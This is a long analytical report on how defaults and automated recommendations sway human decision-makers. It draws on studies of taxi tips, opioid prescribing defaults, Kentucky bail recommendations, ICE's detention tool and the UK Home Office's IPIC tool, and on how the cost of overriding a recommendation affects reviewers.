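Donkor finds that 84% of default adherence arises from the interaction between the effort of typing a tip and the discomfort of leaving a low one, and that neither could sustain it alone. Under the formula, all passengers would enter the tip they preferred if typing took no effort. If a low tip caused no discomfort, passengers could save the whole tip by typing zero, and most would think that worth the effort.

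This suggests that an employer could remove much of a default's influence just by making overrides effortless. But a claims employee differs from a taxi passenger in two ways. First, the suggested tips don't seem to have changed what passengers thought was right, since the estimated costs stayed roughly the same when one company changed its suggestions. An employee who is unsure about a smudged receipt may treat a pre-selected refusal as evidence against the claim, even if rejecting it takes no extra click. Second, the employee saves no money by overriding, so one who doesn't care whether decisions are right has no reason to leave the default. A passenger who doesn't care about tipping can leave it to save money.

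Donkor's estimates also depend on a survey of only 402 people about appropriate tips. Almost all of the statistical uncertainty comes from that survey rather than from the millions of rides.

### Defaults in electronic health records

Doctors see defaults every day in electronic health records, which fill in quantities and suggest orders. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of one such default at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. Half the sites kept their usual screen, which typically filled in 30 tablets for a new opioid painkiller prescription or left the box blank. At the other half, the screen filled in 10 tablets. Prescribers could change the number at any time.

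The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, from six months before the change to 18 months after it. At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. At the sites without it, the share also rose, from 28.4% to 36.0%. After adjusting for differences between the sites and their patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points and reduced the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the increase in the share at almost 16 points. The default's effect was slightly larger after the first six months.

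Over the next 30 days, the researchers found no significant difference in repeat prescriptions, primary care visits, emergency visits or hospital stays. In an exploratory analysis, however, the default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 points higher, and its effect on emergency visits 1.7 points higher, among patients who received schedule II opioids, the most tightly controlled drugs in the trial, than among patients who received other opioids. Ten tablets may have been too few for some of the schedule II patients, although exploratory findings often fail to hold up in later studies.

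A hospital can also base the default number of doses on what patients need. In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) lowered the default from 30 doses to 12 for adolescents and young adults having their tonsils removed. They chose 12 because data from earlier patients showed roughly how many doses people took.

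Defaults have changed which drugs doctors prescribe as well as how much. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, describes a 2015 study by Patel and colleagues in which 204 of 255 doctors received a new search screen that listed only generic equivalents when they looked up a brand-name drug. Compared with the other 51 doctors, their generic prescribing rose by 10.5 points for beta blockers, which treat heart conditions, and by 4 points for cholesterol-lowering statins. For drugs that reduce stomach acid, the estimate was 2.1 points, with a confidence interval from −3.7 to 8.0. The study was not randomised, and it measured prescriptions rather than patients' health.

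The review also covers a hospital emergency department that removed all but one urine test from a standard order list. Urine cultures fell by 46.6% in a before-and-after comparison. Removing tests from a list is a stronger step than pre-selecting one.

### Whether expertise, stakes and time weaken the effect

Defaults still influence trained professionals. The 7.6-point effect among Bronx prescribers is well below the 27-point average, but expertise may have nothing to do with the gap, because the trial changed a pre-filled number while the meta-analysis compared opposite defaults. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) covers trainees, senior doctors and other prescribers in one emergency department. Opioid prescribing fell after the department removed a default quantity, but the study only compared the four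 months before the change with the four months after.

The effect of a default may depend more on doctors' existing habits than on their rank. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* reports that a new default increased prescribing in line with national recommendations only where such prescribing had been uncommon. Where most prescriptions already followed the recommendations, there was little left to change. Surgeons responded much like other doctors.

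The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes weaken the effect of defaults. In *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu Opt Out Costs*, an earlier version of the taxi study, Donkor (2023) predicts that passengers leave the default more often as fares rise. But Jachimowicz and colleagues found no detectable difference in default effects between studies with and without real financial consequences. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), seeing AI advice made participants much less likely to admit that they didn't know an answer, and offering money for accuracy did not significantly weaken this effect. Those experiments displayed the advice without pre-selecting it, though, and a small bonus is a poor proxy for stakes such as a patient's safety or a defendant's freedom.

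In four experiments on donations, White and colleagues found that defaults had a strong effect when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Some participants had only two seconds to decide, and the effect appeared even when participants didn't know their time was limited. Two earlier studies, on light bulbs and hotel amenities, had found no effect of time, but participants in those studies took between 20 seconds and five minutes. Few workplaces impose a two-second limit, but an employee with hundreds of claims to clear may spend only seconds on each, and the donation experiments suggest that a pre-selected button would then have more influence.

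### AI answers that are already in place

Few experiments appear to have compared pre-selecting an AI's answer with merely showing it. Tao and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but it tested batch approval, with nothing ticked in advance. They gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Of the 62 students who could accept all eight at once, 32.3% did so. Of the 65 who had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, 30.8% accepted them all. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points in either direction.

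*The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) reports two online experiments, neither involving AI, in which participants repeatedly chose between two options. In one, a label identified the recommended default, but participants had to click it, and about 73% did so on the first trial. In the other, the computer had already selected the default, and 90% kept it. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, so the comparison is indirect, but the gap is in the expected direction. Effort probably doesn't explain all of it, because participants in the second experiment had to wait two seconds before continuing regardless of their choice.

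Pre-filled text may influence people who don't notice they have a choice. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, suggestions appeared directly in the editor. Some participants saw them as the normal way forward and did not feel they had decided to include them. One described the suggestions as "more like a default". They often accepted text they only loosely agreed with.

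*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that few doctors in real-world pilots used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and that those who did almost always edited them. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the AI wrote 103 words about a patient's knee, elbow and test results, and the doctor sent 59. A draft can still influence a doctor who edits it, since the doctor may shorten it but keep its advice. But if a draft needs a lot of correction, editing it may take more effort than writing a reply from scratch, and the default is then no longer the easier option.

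### When defaults backfire

*How well do nudges work*, a summary of Mertens and colleagues' results, reports that about 15% of nudges may backfire. Defaults can backfire when people learn that the recommended option usually disappoints.

In one version of Roth and colleagues' experiments, the default gave one point less than the alternative in 90% of trials and ten points more in the other 10%, so it was slightly better on average but usually looked like a mistake. Participants who began with the default already selected kept it only 38% of the time by the third trial, and 33% of the time over all 100 trials. When the default was always slightly better, participants kept it 89% of the time.

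Roth and colleagues attribute the difference to people's reliance on a few past experiences. If an event happens in one case out of ten, five remembered cases will include it only 41% of the time. An insurer that pre-selects "hold for a fraud check" could run into the same problem, because most holds would delay an honest customer. However, participants in the experiments saw the results of both options after every choice. Employees seldom get such clear feedback, so they may keep a default for longer, whether it is good or bad.

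People may also reject a default in protest. White and colleagues cite a study of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus. Consent was 75% when parents had to opt in and 52% when consent was the default. According to Roth and colleagues, opting out may have let parents signal that they objected to compulsory vaccination at school. They also cite a study in which clinics booked repeat colonoscopies by default and fewer patients turned up, perhaps because a date chosen by the system felt less like a commitment.

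An unsuitable default can lead more people to ignore it while still moving the average in the intended direction. In 2010, one company's taxi terminals suggested tips of 15%, 20% and 25%, while another's suggested 20%, 25% and 30%. Donkor compared rides with fares of at least $15 and found that the average tip rose from 15.7% to 16.3% with the higher suggestions. But the share of passengers who ignored the suggestions also rose, from 38% to 50%, and the share who left no tip rose from 3% to 6%. He estimates that adding a 15% button to the higher menu would give passengers 69% of the benefit they could gain from a better menu, and would cost drivers 5.4% of their tip revenue. On a claims screen, the equivalent might be a button for asking the customer for a clearer receipt, beside the buttons for accepting and rejecting the refusal.

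## Recommended actions in bail and immigration detention

Courts and immigration authorities in the United States use scoring tools that recommend whether to detain people or release them. Kentucky added recommendations to its bail tool in 2011, and the federal immigration agency removed one from its detention tool in 2017. Each change took effect on a known date, so researchers could compare decisions before and after it. Kentucky offers the better test of why recommendations influence decisions, because its judges could already hear the tool's predictions before 2011.

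### How Kentucky judges set bail

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and telephones a judge within 24 hours. The judge hears a short description of the case and decides within a few minutes how the defendant can leave jail before trial. Judges often set money bail, which requires the defendant to post a sum of money before release. Albright calls release without that requirement "lenient bail."

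In the period Albright studied, from March 2011 to June 2013, the officer also used 12 yes-or-no questions to score the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. The officer then converted the total into a risk level: low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). Judges heard the level but not the number, so they couldn't tell a defendant with 6 points from one with 13 by the level alone.

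Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after the state's jail and prison population had grown substantially over a decade. It recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Officers calculated the risk score the same way as before. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

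The law recommended lenient bail for defendants in the low and moderate bands, who made up about 90% of cases. Judges had previously given lenient bail to only 32% of defendants. The gap arose because the legislature set the cut-off at scores below 14. According to Albright, a cut-off at scores below 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice.

Under this law, a judge who approved a recommendation also granted the defendant a favourable result. An override meant money bail or detention.

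### Two theories with opposite predictions

Albright tests whether recommendations work by informing judges or by changing what a mistake costs them. In her model, judges care about their reputations. Let *D* be the cost to the judge of keeping someone in jail, and *M* the cost of giving lenient bail to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The judge pays nothing if a defendant does the same after posting money bail, because the decision to be strict then looks correct. If *q* is the chance of misconduct and *s* is the chance that a defendant with money bail stays in jail, the judge chooses lenient bail when

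*q* × *M* ≤ *s* × *D*, or *q* ≤ *sD* / *M*.

When *D* is 10, *s* is 0.5 and *M* is 50, the judge gives lenient bail to defendants whose chance of misconduct is 10% or less.

If a recommendation affects the judge only by providing information, it can change only *q*. In Kentucky, a recommendation for lenient bail meant that the defendant was at low or moderate risk, which the judge could already hear from the officer. On this theory, the new law would therefore change nothing.

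If a recommendation lets the judge point to the legislature when a release goes wrong, it protects the judge from blame and lowers *M*. In the approval threshold, *M* is the loss from a wrong approval. If *M* drops from 50 to 25, the judge's cut-off rises from 10% to 20%, and a defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct gets lenient bail although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Under this theory, lenient bail should become more common at low and moderate risk and stay equally common at high risk, where the law recommended nothing.

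### Comparing risk groups over time

A simple before-and-after comparison could include the effects of anything else that changed in Kentucky in June 2011. Albright therefore uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group. They faced the same judges in the same months but received no recommendation, so their results indicate what would have happened to the other defendants without one.

Under the same law, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This would have changed the mix of people in jail at the same time as the recommendations, so Albright removed those offences from the data, which left about 131,000 cases.

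The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50% on a starting rate of 31%. The increase appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 percentage points for defendants who scored 0, whose starting rate was 60%, and 10.1 percentage points for those who scored 13, whose starting rate was 18%.

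The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Albright found no sign that they were diverging before June 2011. But the checklist had taken its current form only on 18 March, so she had less than three months of earlier decisions, in which a slow divergence would be hard to detect.

### The cut-off between moderate and high risk

Albright's other design compares defendants just below and just above the cutoff for a lenient bail recommendation. After June 2011, lenient bail was recommended for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, although their predicted risks were almost the same. Lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it.

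The recommendation accounts for only part of this gap. The judge also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction jumped from around 40% to around 60% at the line. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the new gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail 16% of the time, so the recommendation raised the rate by about 40% for these marginal cases.

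The 6.2 points may also include an effect of the risk levels themselves. The law required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have heard "moderate" or "high" for the first time in June 2011.

The line between low and moderate risk helps to measure this effect. Defendants with 5 and 6 points fell on opposite sides of it, but the law treated them identically. Neither had a recommendation before June 2011, and both had one afterwards. If judges had always used the risk levels, the gap at this line should have stayed the same.

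| Cut-off | Changes at the cut-off after June 2011 | Gap in lenient bail before | Gap after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The earlier gap at the low-moderate line was 80% of the later one (7.9/9.9). Albright infers that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, so the law could have added the levels' effect only in the remaining 20%. At the moderate-high line, 80% of that effect can be no larger than the earlier gap of 6.5 points, which limits the full effect to 8.1 points (6.5/0.8). The law could have added at most 20% of this, or 1.6 points, through the levels. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 of the points, a 30–40% increase in lenient bail.

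These bounds assume the 80% is exact, but it comes from a short and noisy period before the law. The conclusion would hold even if that figure were fairly far off. By the same arithmetic, the lower bound would reach zero only if judges had used the levels in about half of cases and earlier felony convictions made no difference to bail at the line.

The 50% figure describes all low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the 30–40% figure describes those near the high-risk line, so the second is not a share of the first. The unadjusted estimate for defendants near the line was about 40%.

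Albright checks the result on defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of 0, so any judge could see that they were low-risk. They made up 7% of cases. Judges had been giving 66% of them lenient bail, and the recommendation raised that share by 14 to 15 percentage points. It is hard to attribute this increase to judges learning that the defendants were low-risk.

### How far the result establishes blame

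Kentucky provides good evidence that recommendations do more than pass on the tool's predictions. The evidence that they shield judges from blame is weaker, because Albright does not measure blame. She cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. These examples make the blame explanation plausible, but they do not show what Kentucky judges were thinking. In her abstract for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright makes the broader claim that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions" and work through "preferences", which fits the evidence better.

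Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute. A judge who believes that courts should respect the legislature's wishes would give lenient bail more often after June 2011, even without fearing a scandal. Having to give a reason for an override may also have discouraged some judges from overriding. But the reason could be just two or three words, so the added effort probably explains only a small part of the 15-point change.

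Changes in judges' beliefs about risk could still explain part of the effect. The risk levels were relative, so judges knew that moderate-risk defendants were more likely to miss court than low-risk ones, but not how likely. A judge who had assumed that 40% of moderate-risk defendants missed court might conclude from the recommendation that the real figure was much lower. Albright's first theory excludes this possibility because it assumes that judges learn only the risk level from the recommendation. This explanation is less convincing for misdemeanour defendants with no points, whom most judges were already willing to release.

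If blame explains the increase in Kentucky, it is because the recommendation protected judges from blame for releasing people. That would also differ from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a judge fears the consequences of a failed override. A Kentucky judge who overrode a recommendation for lenient bail was being stricter than the law advised, and few people would ever learn that the defendant could safely have gone home.

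Stevenson and Doleac (2018) make the same argument about political cover in a policy brief on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia. Kentucky judges are elected, and voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime. They also cite evidence that judges give harsher sentences as re-election approaches. If recommendations work by providing cover, they should most influence the judges who have the most to fear from voters. Researchers could test this by comparing judges at different points in their terms.

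### Why more lenient bail led to few extra releases

Stevenson and Doleac describe the Kentucky reform as a disappointment. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who left jail before trial rose only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of these defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

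This is compatible with Albright's large effect, partly because Albright measures the first bail decision, while Stevenson and Doleac's headline figure is the number of people released from jail. Before the reform, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail but 63% were released, which suggests that nearly half of those given money bail posted it and got out. If 15 more defendants in every hundred receive lenient bail, and nearly half of them would have got out anyway, only about eight more people leave jail.

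The actual increase was smaller still. Judges may have mainly switched defendants for whom they would otherwise have set low, affordable bail. Kentucky judges could also change the terms for people who had not posted bail within 24 hours, so some who benefited might have got out a day or two later without the reform. The citation rule may also have contributed. If police stop arresting people for minor offences, the remaining defendants are harder to release, and a before-and-after comparison that ignores this will understate the effect of the recommendations.

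The results look further apart than they are because the studies use different benchmarks. Albright compares the 15-point rise in lenient bail with the 31% who had previously received it, an increase of about 50%. Stevenson and Doleac compare a 4-point rise with the 37 points that full compliance would have produced, or about 11% of the possible change. Albright's result also looks modest by that standard, because full compliance would have raised lenient bail by 69 points and the actual rise was 22% of that. After the reform, judges in her data would still have been overriding more than half of all recommendations.

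The studies also cover different periods. Albright's data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky adopted another risk tool. Stevenson and Doleac follow releases for longer and find that within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its pre-reform level. That fall has many possible causes, including judges returning to their old habits, and the brief's figures don't include a comparison group like Albright's high-risk defendants.

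Judges also differed widely. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others almost never did. The judge assigned to a case could affect a defendant's chance of release without money bail far more than the recommendation did, which raised it by 15 percentage points on average.

Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and two successive governors supported the reform. This fits the idea that judges follow lenient recommendations more readily when the people who control their careers want them to. But New Jersey made many other changes to its bail system at the same time, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the appointments mattered.

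### Missed court dates, rearrests and racial gaps

Albright measures what judges decided but does not track defendants afterwards. Stevenson's longer article on the Kentucky law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), finds that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases. It finds no effect on racial gaps in pretrial detention after allowing for different trends in different parts of the state.

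Some increase in missed court dates was almost unavoidable, since people in jail cannot miss court. The increase does not prove that the extra releases were mistakes. Whether they were depends on how many of the newly released defendants came to court and committed no new crimes, and on how much jail would have harmed them.

### The immigration detention tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, or ICE, is the federal agency that arrests and detains people for immigration violations. In 2012 it began using a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which combines database records with an interview and rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. As Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, explain, the tool could originally produce four recommendations:

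- detain without bond;
- detain, but allow release on a bond of a stated amount;
- refer the decision to a supervisor;
- release.

A supervisor reviewed the recommendation and any comments, and made the final decision. ICE took the bond option out of the tool in 2015.

On 5 June 2017, ICE also stopped the tool from recommending release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. At the same time, ICE cut referrals by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than 90% of cases. People could still be released, but NYCLU, a civil liberties group that sued ICE for records about the change, points out that officers now had to override the recommendation manually.

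*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions before and after that date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. The drop was sudden, so a gradual change in attitudes or in the people ICE arrested is unlikely to explain it.

Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. A recommendation that applies to almost everyone reveals little about any one person, so officers using it purely as information should have given it less weight and relied more on the file. Hausman concludes that officers and supervisors did little to adjust their reliance on the tool.

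Supervisors reinforced the change by becoming more likely to overrule officers who ordered release despite a recommendation to detain. This offset part of the small increase in officers' disagreement with the tool. An officer who expects a supervisor to reverse a release has less reason to order one, even if nobody would blame the officer for trying.

### Why the ICE result cannot separate information from recommendation

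Kentucky left its scoring unchanged, but ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores on the same day it removed the release option. An officer who detained more people after 5 June may have believed those people were more likely to disappear, responded to the recommendation, or both. Hausman could not measure how much each change contributed.

The fall in releases reflects both the loss of recommendations to release and a reduction in referrals, the cases that reached supervisors with no recommendation either way. Before June 2017, supervisors received more of these cases and may have released some of the people involved. After the change, many similar cases would have arrived with a recommendation to detain.

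Researchers could have separated the effects of the scores and the recommendations, as they can in Kentucky, only if ICE had changed the two on different dates or for different groups of people. The result is still good evidence that editing a tool can change policy. Hausman argues that ICE decided as a matter of policy to detain more people and carried out that decision through software, and that agencies should make such changes publicly, as they would other policy changes.

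### Overriding release and overriding detention

Before June 2017, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time, but they virtually never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman compares this with override rates among judges:

| Reviewers | Overrides of lenient recommendations | Overrides of harsh recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Virtually none |
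| Virginia judges, at sentencing | 57% | 27% |
| Judges in a study of criminal bail | 12% | Over half |

In Virginia, lenient recommendations were for diversion, which means probation, a community penalty or a shorter jail term for people who would otherwise go to prison or jail under the sentencing guidelines.

The ICE figures match what McLaughlin and Spiess would expect if reviewers fear blame for a release that goes wrong. The bail judges in the last row did the opposite, so fear of blame doesn't produce the same pattern everywhere. Override rates also depend on where the designers set the cut-offs. If a tool recommends release more often than reviewers think wise, they will override many of those recommendations even if they don't fear blame. Kentucky's legislature deliberately set such a cut-off, which is one reason the state's judges overrode so many recommendations.

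ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman suggests this may be because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges decide independently. Officers may also have favoured detention. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers and supervisors disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone low-risk than high-risk. To disagree, they had to enter an explanation, so they accepted extra work to be stricter.

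Some of the details are consistent with officers trying to avoid blame. In 157,732 cases from May 2015 to October 2016, officers disagreed with low ratings for danger to the public more often than with low ratings for flight risk. An officer would probably face more criticism for releasing someone who commits a violent crime than for releasing someone who disappears. But the tool may also have been worse at judging danger, which could have justified the extra disagreement.

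Politics seems to have influenced officers as well. The Obama administration had introduced the tool partly to nudge officers towards less detention, and ICE agents had sued that administration over its immigration policies. As the 2016 election approached, officers' rate of disagreement with the tool rose from about 4% to almost 14%. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers could use the explanation box to express political opposition. A reviewer who objects to the purpose of a recommendation may override it for reasons largely unrelated to the individual case.

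### When the agency changes the tool to suit its reviewers

ICE went through 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016. Koulish and Calvo report that the administration added, removed and reweighted risk factors to reduce disagreement among officers and supervisors. Disagreement was very high at first and then declined. Part of the decline probably came from officers getting used to the tool, since their rate of disagreement fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, while a single version was in use. But part of it came from revisions that brought the tool's recommendations closer to what officers already wanted to do.

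The approval rate can therefore rise even if the recommendations have no influence on reviewers. Suppose officers would detain 95 of every 100 people whatever the tool recommends. If the tool recommends release for the other five and for 15 of the people the officers would detain, the officers override 15 recommendations and the approval rate is 85%. If the agency then edits the tool to recommend release for only those five, the approval rate rises to 100%, although the officers' decisions haven't changed.

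Koulish and Evans find that ICE detained lower-risk people at almost the same rate as higher-risk people. They also find that by 2019 it was detaining nearly everyone without bond, regardless of risk. They argue that the tool, which the government introduced to limit detention, had come to legitimise it.

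## The extra effort needed to reject a recommendation

ICE officers who disagreed with the detention tool had to enter an explanation, and Kentucky judges who refused lenient bail had to give the pretrial officer a reason. Both requirements add to the effort of rejecting a recommendation, which is *k* in the approval threshold. An employer can increase or reduce this effort without changing the predictions or recommendations.

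### Kinds of override cost

| Requirement | Cost to the reviewer | What the employer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Extra click or screen | Seconds of effort | Nothing |
| Reason code, ticked on a list | Seconds, or longer if no reason fits | Which problems recur |
| Written explanation | Minutes of effort, and exposure if others read it | Details that no list anticipated |
| Second signature | Waiting, and exposure to a colleague's judgement | Whether a second person agrees |
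| Delay before the override takes effect | An open case and perhaps an angry customer | Nothing, unless someone uses the time to check |
| Name in a report | Exposure to blame | Who overrides most often |
| Different time limits for changing approvals and overrides | Depends on which decision stays open longer | Which decisions people later regret |

The effect of the time limits is hard to predict. Suppose an insurer gives employees a week to change a rejection but only an hour to change an acceptance, and they catch half their mistaken rejections during that week. The expected loss from a mistaken rejection falls from 10 to 5. If *A* is 10 and rejecting carries no other loss, the approval threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67 (10/15), so employees should reject more recommendations at first.

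After the first hour, employees can change only their rejections, so the number of approvals can still rise but cannot fall. If they first reject 20 of 100 recommendations and later reverse five of those rejections, approvals rise from 80 to 85. Any wrong approvals among the first 80 remain.

### Collecting information without deterring overrides

Having to choose a reason code only discourages reviewers from rejecting recommendations unless somebody reads the codes. If an insurer sees that reviewers chose "wrong address" when rejecting 40 recommended refusals in a week, it can fix the software that checks the weather at each customer's home.

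Even a well-used list gives one-sided information if it applies only to overrides. The insurer learns why employees overrode those 40 refusals, but not why they accepted hundreds of others, some of them wrongly.

An employer can avoid both problems by asking for a reason after either decision. *k* is then the same for both choices and cancels out, so the threshold returns to *A* / (*A* + *O*), the same as when overriding takes no extra effort.

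Asking reviewers to explain every decision takes much more staff time than asking them to explain only overrides. If a reason takes 20 seconds and reviewers approve 950 of 1,000 recommendations, explaining the 50 overrides takes about 17 minutes, while explaining every decision takes over five and a half hours. Asking about a random 5% of all decisions would also take about 17 minutes, but only two or three of those 50 decisions would be overrides. The employer could instead have someone else study the overrides afterwards, which would require no extra work from the reviewers.

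A colleague who has to sign off on a decision may spot a mistake, but if only overrides need a second signature, the colleague never sees mistaken approvals. Reviewers may also stop overriding if they expect to be overruled, as ICE officers might have done when supervisors began to reverse more of their decisions to release people.

### How staff accept and reject recommendations in IPIC

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases its enforcement staff should act on next. In October 2024, it released redacted user guides after a freedom-of-information request. One of them, *IPIC* (2023), explains the tool screen by screen for staff in Reporting and Offender Management.

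A member of staff searches for recommended cases, opens one from a list and sees the person's details beside three options: accept, reject or place on hold. The steps for accepting and rejecting differ:

| Step | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | Check the data in IPIC and in the main case system | The same |
| Reason | None | Tick at least one |
| Written explanation | None | Required if the reason is not on the list, otherwise "desirable" |
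| To finish | Press Confirm | Press Confirm |
| Afterwards | Book the action in the main case system | Record any updates in the main case system |

Placing a case on hold also requires a ticked reason, so accepting is the only option for which staff need not give one.

According to *Automating the hostile environment*, an article by the British campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International thinks both differences push officials towards accepting. It asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping recommendations when rejecting them takes more work.

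In the Reporting and Offender Management guide, staff can often give the required explanation for a rejection by ticking a listed reason. The screen labels the text box "optional", and staff must write something only if none of the reasons fits. Rejecting a recommendation may therefore take just a few extra seconds. Accepting one also creates work later, because nothing happens to the person until someone books the action in the main case system, so accepting could take longer overall.

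Reading the file may create a larger difference in effort. The Home Office tells staff to check the main case system, especially its notes, before making any decision. Someone who skips this check can still accept a recommendation in two clicks, but to reject one they must tick a reason, and finding a truthful reason usually means reading the file.

As in the insurance example, the longer window for changing rejections could either increase or reduce the number of final rejections. Staff might be more willing to reject because they can correct a mistake, but they also have more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than to do the reverse.

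### The dispute over IPIC

The Home Office's account of IPIC appears in a *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection and freedom-of-information law. The Home Office describes the tool as a set of business rules that include or exclude cases according to fixed conditions. The rules start with the widest possible pool of records, managers can narrow that pool to suit their priorities, and the tool lists the results in order of priority. The Home Office says it did not train the tool on data, as it would a machine-learning model, and that the tool does no profiling.

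The Home Office also says that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. It says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Without an acceptance target, staff have one less reason to approve. But staff who have to clear a certain number of cases would still have a reason to choose the quicker option, and Privacy International says Home Office staff face "punishing targets and casework backlogs".

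The Home Office checks a random sample of data from its business rules once a year. This can reveal a faulty rule, but not whether staff notice when a rule produces an unsuitable recommendation.

The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool suggests which case to work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the Home Office has withheld the list of actions, arguing that migrants could use it to evade enforcement.

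The ICO accepted the Home Office's description and let it keep the redactions. The ICO was deciding which documents the public could see and did not test how carefully staff review recommendations.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO to examine IPIC and a second tool, which helps staff decide whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. In its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. In its view, human involvement may sometimes be so limited that the decision is legally fully automated, in breach of Article 22(1) of the UK GDPR.

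Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the 94-page complaint asks for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the two tools. Privacy International's earlier complaint about GPS tagging had led to a formal warning. As of 30 May 2026, the group's website listed no outcome for the newer complaint.

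The Home Office does not appear to have published how often staff accept IPIC's recommendations. It could probably work this out easily, since the review screen shows the number of recommended, accepted, rejected and held cases. We know that the tool makes rejecting a recommendation take more effort than accepting it, but without those figures we can't tell whether this changes any decisions.

An acceptance rate alone can't show whether staff accepted the right recommendations. It would be more informative to compare the rate before and after a change to the rejection form, or to have independent caseworkers review a sample of accepted cases.

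### Hard stops and written justifications in medicine

Medical researchers have run randomised trials that varied the effort needed to override software, though the software applied fixed rules instead of AI. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports one such trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia.

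A hard stop is an alert that blocks an order outright. The trial's "nearly" hard stop appeared when a clinician ordered both warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. The researchers counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the triggering drug within ten minutes. In this report, that response counts as approving the recommendation to avoid the combination.

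Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 hard-stop alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have given about 26 desired responses to the 194 alerts, so the hard stop added about 85.

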